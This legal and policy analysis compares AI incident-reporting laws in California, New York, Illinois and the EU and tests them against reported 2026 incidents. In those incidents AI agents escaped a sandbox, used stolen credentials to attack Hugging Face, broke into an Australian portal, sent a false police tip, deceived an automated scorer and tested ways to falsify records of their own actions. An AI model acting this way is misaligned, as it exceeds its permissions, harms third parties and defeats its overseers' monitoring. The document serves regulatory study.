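Two of the four routes fit the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's sandbox failed, and its agents went beyond the targets it had assigned them. (The bill doesn't define "user", but in an internal test the word would sensibly include the developer's own staff.) It is harder to say whether the risk of a critical harm increased. The agents were looking for information about how the test was scored and showed no sign of targeting power stations or water systems. But hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills, reduced safeguards and stolen credentials were active on the open internet. The attack probably meets the definition, though OpenAI could reasonably have argued otherwise.

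OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so a report on the attack would have been due by July 23. The company had already disclosed the attack publicly by then. Earlier, on July 4, agents had knocked out an internal software store that they had also taken over. If OpenAI knew this the same day and it counted as an incident, a report on it would have been due by July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report wouldn't automatically have stopped the tests, which resumed that day, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to ask about them.

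The Australian Medicare breach probably would not have counted as a safety incident under the bill. The agent acted without instructions when it broke into the statistics portal, but it only read program files and created a small test file, which is far less than $500 million of damage. The bill also defines critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have in California, which would exclude most foreign systems from the cyberattack category. If the breach did count, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15, three days after its security team documented it and 26 days before it emailed the Australian agency. The report would have gone to the California government, and the reporting clause would not have required OpenAI to warn Australia any sooner.

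The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would not count as an "artificial intelligence safety incident" under SB 1047, because the definition covers small warnings only when they point toward a very large harm. Even if detectives had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent person, that would have been a grave wrong to one person, far short of a mass-casualty event.

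### Support and opposition

Wiener argued that governments had been too slow with earlier technologies. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him telling TechCrunch, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. The Assembly committee called its requirements "not onerous", pointing out that they applied only to models costing over $100 million and resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

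Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 if the bill was amended. After the legislature adopted many of the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous", Nidumolu reported for Reuters.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. In its letter, it argued that the risk of biological or nuclear weapons was a matter of national security, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is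 slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to state bodies, but he was right that the company said little about whether the safety duties themselves were sensible.

Lofgren's letter was more substantive. She thought that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties, and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical disasters while largely ignoring existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The August amendments partly addressed this by limiting liability to harm that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled, but left developers to guess how a court would interpret "materially".

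An earlier version of SB 1047 let developers claim an exemption for safe models, but they had to decide whether a model was safe before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", and the committee accepted the objection and removed the exemption. That made the bill more coherent but also stricter, because every covered model now had to meet its requirements.

### The veto

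Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for regulation. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that a state had no role in regulating potential national security risks. The objections were to the design of the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
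- It ignored how people used a model, such as whether the setting was high-risk or involved sensitive data. A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.
- It lacked a sufficient basis in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

Wiener responded that the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a law based on use could cover a small model that controls hospital equipment and exempt a large one that drafts emails. But use is a poor guide to the disasters the bill addressed. A model that can help someone make a bioweapon is dangerous wherever that person gets access to it. Most of the incidents of 2026 also happened while developers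 were training or testing their models, which is another reason not to rely on use alone.

Newsom's point about small models was stronger. The bill let the state update the computing threshold starting in 2027, but allowed only inflation adjustments to the $100 million minimum training cost. The Assembly committee had already acknowledged that if training became cheap enough for a dangerous model to cost less than that, the legislature would have to change the law again.

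The demand for evidence is harder to assess. Evidence about rare disasters will always be thin, and incident reports are one of the few ways to collect more. Newsom didn't discuss the reporting duty in his message, and neither did OpenAI or Lofgren in their letters, so the veto is little evidence of whether the duty was a good idea. Newsom then assembled a group of academics and industry experts to advise on AI policy, according to Anthropic's (2025) endorsement of SB 53.

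## The "critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition in laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and none of the AI breakouts disclosed in 2026 clearly met the definition.

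SB 53 grew out of the work of the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but disclose enough for others to check. According to *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report also raised the possibility of a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 created a confidential reporting system instead. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release, but the reporting duty also covers unreleased models, which mattered more in 2026.

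### Four kinds of incident

Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Compromised weights. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
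- Deception. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

"Bodily injury" has no minimum severity, but financial damage doesn't count for compromised weights or loss of control. If an agent running a warehouse escaped its operator's control and drove a robot over a worker's foot, the model's developer would have to report it. If the agent instead wiped the company's records at a cost of $300 million, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

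The condition is a particular problem when a model's weights are stolen, because the thief may wait months before using them. Even if the developer discovered the theft on the first day, it would have no duty to report it until use of the model had hurt someone. By then it might be impossible to tell whose model had caused the harm.

Only the deception category is risk-based. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires judging both a model's behavior and the odds of a disaster.

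### What "catastrophic risk" means

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

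- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" could exclude a large harm made up of many small ones. If an agent defrauded 1.5 million people of $1,000 each over a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a court might treat them as 1.5 million small incidents. An earlier draft avoided this problem by including a "scheme, or course of conduct".

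The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). SB 1047's test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably find the information, so that bill might have covered a recipe printed in an obscure journal, which SB 53 excludes. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

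It isn't clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a paying customer uses a model to make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people, but the attack kills eight. On the natural reading, the risk materializes only if the harm passes the threshold, so eight deaths wouldn't count. Nor would they fit the other categories, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer. The developer might therefore have no duty to report a fatal chemical attack that its model made possible. The legislature surely didn't intend that, and a court might stretch the definition to avoid it.

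### How the definition became narrower

The July 2025 draft covered much more. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of that draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, any unauthorized access to a model's weights counted as a critical safety incident, whether or not it caused an injury. Loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted without any test of catastrophic risk.

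By September the legislature had added the conditions about harm and risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described these as part of a set of changes to address opponents' concerns. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The bill had also moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may make companies somewhat less guarded, although the attorney general still enforces the law.

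The table compares the final definition with the one in SB 1047, under which an incident of any kind counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on its own | Counts if it raises the risk | Counts if loss of control causes death or injury |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights, or they escape | Counts if it raises the risk | Unauthorized access, modification or copying counts if it causes death or injury |
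| Safety controls fail critically | Counts if it raises the risk | No general category |
| Someone misuses a model | Unauthorized use for critical harm counts if it raises the risk | Counts once a catastrophic risk materializes |
| A model deceives its developer | No separate category | Counts if it subverts controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased risk |
| Scale of the disaster | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

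SB 53 is better than SB 1047 in a few respects. It puts a number on casualties, names deception, and has no minimum training cost, so a model won't fall outside the law because training gets cheaper. The word "materially" also sets a minimum increase in risk, which SB 1047 lacked, although nobody has said how large that increase must be. But SB 53 mostly won't produce warnings about stolen weights and failed controls before anyone is hurt, as SB 1047 would have.

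### How a developer reports

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 would have set a 72-hour deadline, which could start once the developer had reason to believe an incident had happened. SB 53 mentions only discovery, which gives a company more room to investigate slowly.

The reporting form calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand more detail.

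When a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. If terrorists steal a model and the developer learns that they plan to use it tomorrow, the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident because it hasn't injured anyone. SB 53 therefore wouldn't require the developer to call the police, though any sensible company would.

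Members of the public can submit reports too. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Public reports could be useful, since outside researchers exposed several of the 2026 incidents, but an outsider will rarely know enough to explain why an event meets the definition.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not require the developer or the state to tell the victim. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that Cal OES may find it difficult to say anything useful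 about an incident without revealing which developer was involved.

All frontier developers have to report incidents, but the penalty for failing to applies only to large ones. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer.

SB 53 also lets federal reporting rules replace California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, even if it doesn't require any report to California. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Following it counts as compliance with SB 53, but falling short of it is a violation. Otherwise voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this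 option.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a problem that never becomes a reportable incident. Their value depends on the quality of the assessments, which SB 53 leaves companies to design.

The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition of "critical safety incident", which includes compromised weights that lead only to property damage and covers foundation models below the computing threshold. This definition only helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, and doesn't widen what the company must report.

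### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

If SB 53 applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline for a report would have been August 4, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Most of the definition is easy to rule out:

- Compromised weights: the agents are not known to have taken a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured.
- Catastrophe: the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.
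- Loss of control: OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but again nobody was injured.

The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They concluded that it was "far from clear" that the intrusion qualified.

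The statute's deception provision applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. A later investigation by METR and Redwood researchers strengthens the case for deception, since it found agents testing ways to falsify records of their own actions. It also found that the agents almost always tried to deceive the automated scorer, and rarely a person. The statute doesn't specify whether fooling a company's scorer counts as deceiving the company, but it probably should count if the company uses the scorer to help monitor its models.

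Sources disagree more plainly about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" refers to deception to subvert controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets. If the exception covered everything that happened during a test, it would exclude much of the behavior developers are most likely to see.

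The hardest element is materially increased catastrophic risk. The intrusion resembles two kinds of conduct in the definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It also showed that such agents could complete an attack on a real company. But Arnold and Llerena considered an event with no injuries and limited financial harm too remote from the mass casualties or enormous damage that the law describes. The law also requires the deception itself to occur "in a manner that" demonstrates the increased risk, so evidence that the agents were good at hacking may not be enough.

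The intrusion therefore probably wasn't reportable, though OpenAI could have filed a report in good faith. Jonathan Snow, who heads Cal OES's homeland security division, told legislators on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, declined to give a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

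Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the test is circular. A developer often can't know whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased, until someone has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the findings first. The July 2025 draft would have avoided most of this difficulty. Its loss-of-control category included damage to property rights, so an intrusion that stole code and credentials would have had a good chance of qualifying.

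### The other breakouts of 2026

The year's other cases are even less likely to qualify as critical safety incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico, found that none of the summer's breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered the law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reached the same conclusion about the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents.

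Anthropic's first three cases showed little sign of deception. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that Claude hadn't broken out of a sandbox. The outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Claude had been told there was no connection. Guru added that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, and suggested reviewing whether the computing threshold was still right. An injury caused by that model wouldn't have been reportable under SB 53 either, although the law encourages voluntary reports about models below the threshold.

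The false police tip and the visa applications fall outside the definition for simpler reasons. They injured nobody, and the models misled outsiders rather than their developer. Even if detectives had arrested someone because of the tip, the arrest wouldn't have been a bodily injury.

Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, but the difference between the bills was deliberate. A Cal OES spokesperson told the same outlet that the law isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair reason to have some threshold, but a weaker reason for one that excludes an autonomous attack by hundreds of agents on an uninvolved company.

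### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill originally used the term "safety incident" and defined it much as SB 1047 had. The definition covered any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered autonomous behavior, the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorized use, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

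This wording was an important improvement on SB 1047's because it could cover events that provided evidence of a danger without creating it. An agent's escape through an old flaw might therefore count even if the company then fixed the flaw. The Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified because it gave strong evidence that agents could attack an outside company unprompted, whether or not it made a later disaster more likely.

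Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Arnold and Llerena note that New York now defines a "critical safety incident" the same way California does. Large developers have 72 hours to report one, as in the original bill. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York therefore kept a fast deadline but dropped the definition under which fast reporting was most useful. A three-day deadline is valuable if someone has just stolen a company's model weights and the government could still help contain the theft. It matters less if the report comes after people have died, since the authorities will usually know about the deaths already, though they may not know that an AI model was involved.

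### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though another law firm gives the date as July 7. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

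The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety framework and the audits as starting on January 1, 2028. It doesn't list incident reporting among the delayed duties, so reporting should begin in 2027.

The main difference from the other two states is the annual audit by an independent third party. An auditor could find an event that the company overlooked or decided not to report, but would be applying the same narrow definition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, also describes annual reports by the emergency agency, an exemption from public records requests, and a power to issue guidance. Guidance could clarify what "deceptive techniques" means, though an agency can't use it to remove a condition from the statute.

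| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
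| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Law firms disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and sees a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". For incidents, the first description is more accurate. A large developer subject to all three laws can decide once whether an event qualifies, and from 2027 will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. But because the definitions match, an event that falls outside California's doesn't have to be reported in New York or Illinois either.

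### California's first year

Cal OES runs the system through its cybersecurity center. According to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through a secure portal. Developers can also use the portal to send summaries of their internal risk assessments.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone has filed an incident report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow at the August hearing. Snow gave no number, but said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident hadn't met the threshold. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures. Since then, the agency had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, begun writing procedures for responding to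 a serious report, and started reviewing the law's thresholds.

Some of this work arguably should have come earlier, since the law had been in force for seven months. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the law would produce. She also said loss of control requires a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which overstates the threshold, because one injury is enough. Some developers may misread the definition too, given that the committee's chair did.

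The first annual summary is due in January 2027. If no event has qualified, it may not mention the incidents that made 2026 notable, so an empty report would not be evidence that the year was safe.

The California Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53 covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, so it doesn't have to consider whether "critical safety incident" is too narrow. The legislature would have to amend the law to change the incident definition, because no agency can change it by regulation.

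Doing so now has considerable support. In August OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On November 18 the state published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them in consultation with outside experts and Cal OES, the agency that receives the incident reports.

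A week earlier the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. They recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also say that the early choice of how to triage incoming information, or sort it by urgency, will shape how the state manages risks for years.

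These two recommendations depend on each other. Under the current definition, Cal OES will probably receive too few reports to need much triage. If the legislature extends the definition to stolen weights and escaped agents that haven't yet hurt anyone, the agency will have to distinguish a harmless escape from the start of something worse, often within hours and with only the developer's short statement to go on. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined Cal OES.

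## The "serious incident" in the European Union, and duties in Australia, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines by the resulting harm. A single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights is enough, so the definition covers a lot that California's leaves out. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face, though it is less clear that it had to. California officials considered the attack below their own threshold.

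### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
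- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "leads to" make this a harm-based definition. As in California, the theft of a model's weights probably doesn't count until it leads to harm.

A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to count, while a breach of rights doesn't have to be serious, at least on the face of the text. If an agent shut down a regional power grid for two days and engineers then restored it completely, the disruption would be serious but arguably reversible. The blackout would then count only if it also killed or badly hurt someone, or did serious damage to property or the environment. In practice a two-day blackout nearly always does, but it's strange that the law should count it for those harms and not for the disruption itself.

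The word "indirectly" makes the definition much wider. When AI systems hurt people, it is mostly through someone else's decision, and without this word a company could argue that the doctor, the bank or the customer had caused the harm. The definition also doesn't explain "incident", so it could cover deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed.

### Two reporting duties

The Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents, for different companies and with different regulators.

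Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, those used where a failure could badly affect people's safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country concerned. The provider must then investigate and take corrective measures, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains.

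These rules were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission didn't mention Article 73 by name, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little practical use before December 2027.

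Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026.

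Both duties can apply to the same event. Suppose a recruitment tool built on a frontier model rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity. Once the high-risk rules apply, the tool's maker might have to report this to a national authority, and the model's developer might have to report it to the AI Office.

The shared definition fits the second duty badly because it refers to an AI "system", while Article 55 is about models. A model isn't a system until someone adds an interface or tools. The mismatch matters less for agents, because an agent with a browser and a set of passwords is plainly a system.

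### The Commission's draft guidance

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73. The guidance doesn't cover Article 55(1)(c), as the law firm Freshfields points out, so a frontier developer can use it only by analogy.

Under the draft, "indirectly" includes harm that follows when someone acts on a system's output. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The doctor's decision does not break the causal link between the error and the injury. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can count as well as intended use, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

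Longer causal chains are harder to judge. If a model's user sells a criminal a flaw that the model found in hospital software, and a patient dies after the criminal's attack shuts down an emergency room, the model contributed to the death, but through two people who each chose to break the law. The medical example doesn't settle this kind of case, which is the kind frontier developers are most likely to face.

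The draft sets a fairly low bar for serious harm to health. Taylor Wessing (2025) lists life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and conditions that require or prolong a hospital stay. Medical treatment to prevent any of these also counts. The hospital patient who took an overdose because of faulty dosing software, and spent the night under observation, would therefore probably have suffered serious harm. (For software that is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.)

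The draft guidance is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman, it requires reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as discriminatory recruitment tools or credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. Some limit is sensible, since otherwise a single unfair rejection letter could require a report. But that part of the Act's definition doesn't include the word "serious", and guidance can't add it, so a court could disagree with the Commission.

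### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives frontier developers specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

In Commitment 9, signatories promise to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The reporting deadline depends on what happened. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the deadlines for frontier models, which the table compares with those in Article 73.

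| What the incident led to | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Frontier models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

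Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. If the company still lacks some of the information, it notes this and files anyway. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code is better designed than California's SB 53 in one important respect, because it lets a company report a suspicion and correct it later. Arnold and Llerena criticized SB 53 because a developer may need to finish an investigation before it can know whether an event is reportable. The Code also sets the shortest deadlines for events where a regulator might still limit the damage, which is why a death has a longer deadline than a cyberattack.

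The table's cybersecurity category isn't one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code may set a deadline only for breaches that also cause a listed harm, or signatories may have agreed to report serious breaches whether or not they cause one. The first reading is more faithful to the Act, but the category would apply more often under the second, since a theft of model weights rarely causes a listed harm within five days.

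The Code also covers near-misses, which the Act doesn't mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) counts three measures that refer to them. For example, a company may have to reassess its safety framework if near-misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Companies therefore have to learn from near-misses, even though they don't have to report each one. Hennis also cites a passage stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, though a claimant's lawyer could still ask for the report.

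The rules for what follows a report are less developed. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU system doesn't require an independent external investigation. A company that fails to contain its model therefore writes its own account of the cause.

### Fines and other powers

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

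The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. According to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, the Office can obtain access to models and run independent evaluations (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He thinks the Office has adequate powers but lacks resources and political backing.

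Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or moved to a different model. This is a weakness when the model was never on sale. OpenAI had stopped using its research model on July 25, so the EU had nothing left to recall. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require measures such as limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

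### The first enforcement test

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Office sent to providers of general-purpose models on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. They also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

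On September 11, after the incidents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and mentioned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on the RubyGems attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, so Soares's claim that the Act required a report goes further than the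 evidence.

Accounts of what OpenAI did report also conflict. Hennis wrote that the company's report concerned the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about the wiki. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since GovAI also describes a notification about Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI reported its worst known incident and left out the milder ones, which suggests that it interprets "serious" fairly narrowly.

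In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) lists the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. More than a year after the reporting duty began, the Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been. It also asked where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. Another question concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

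The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel the AI Office was asking whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

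In early December, a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not describe the matter as an investigation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

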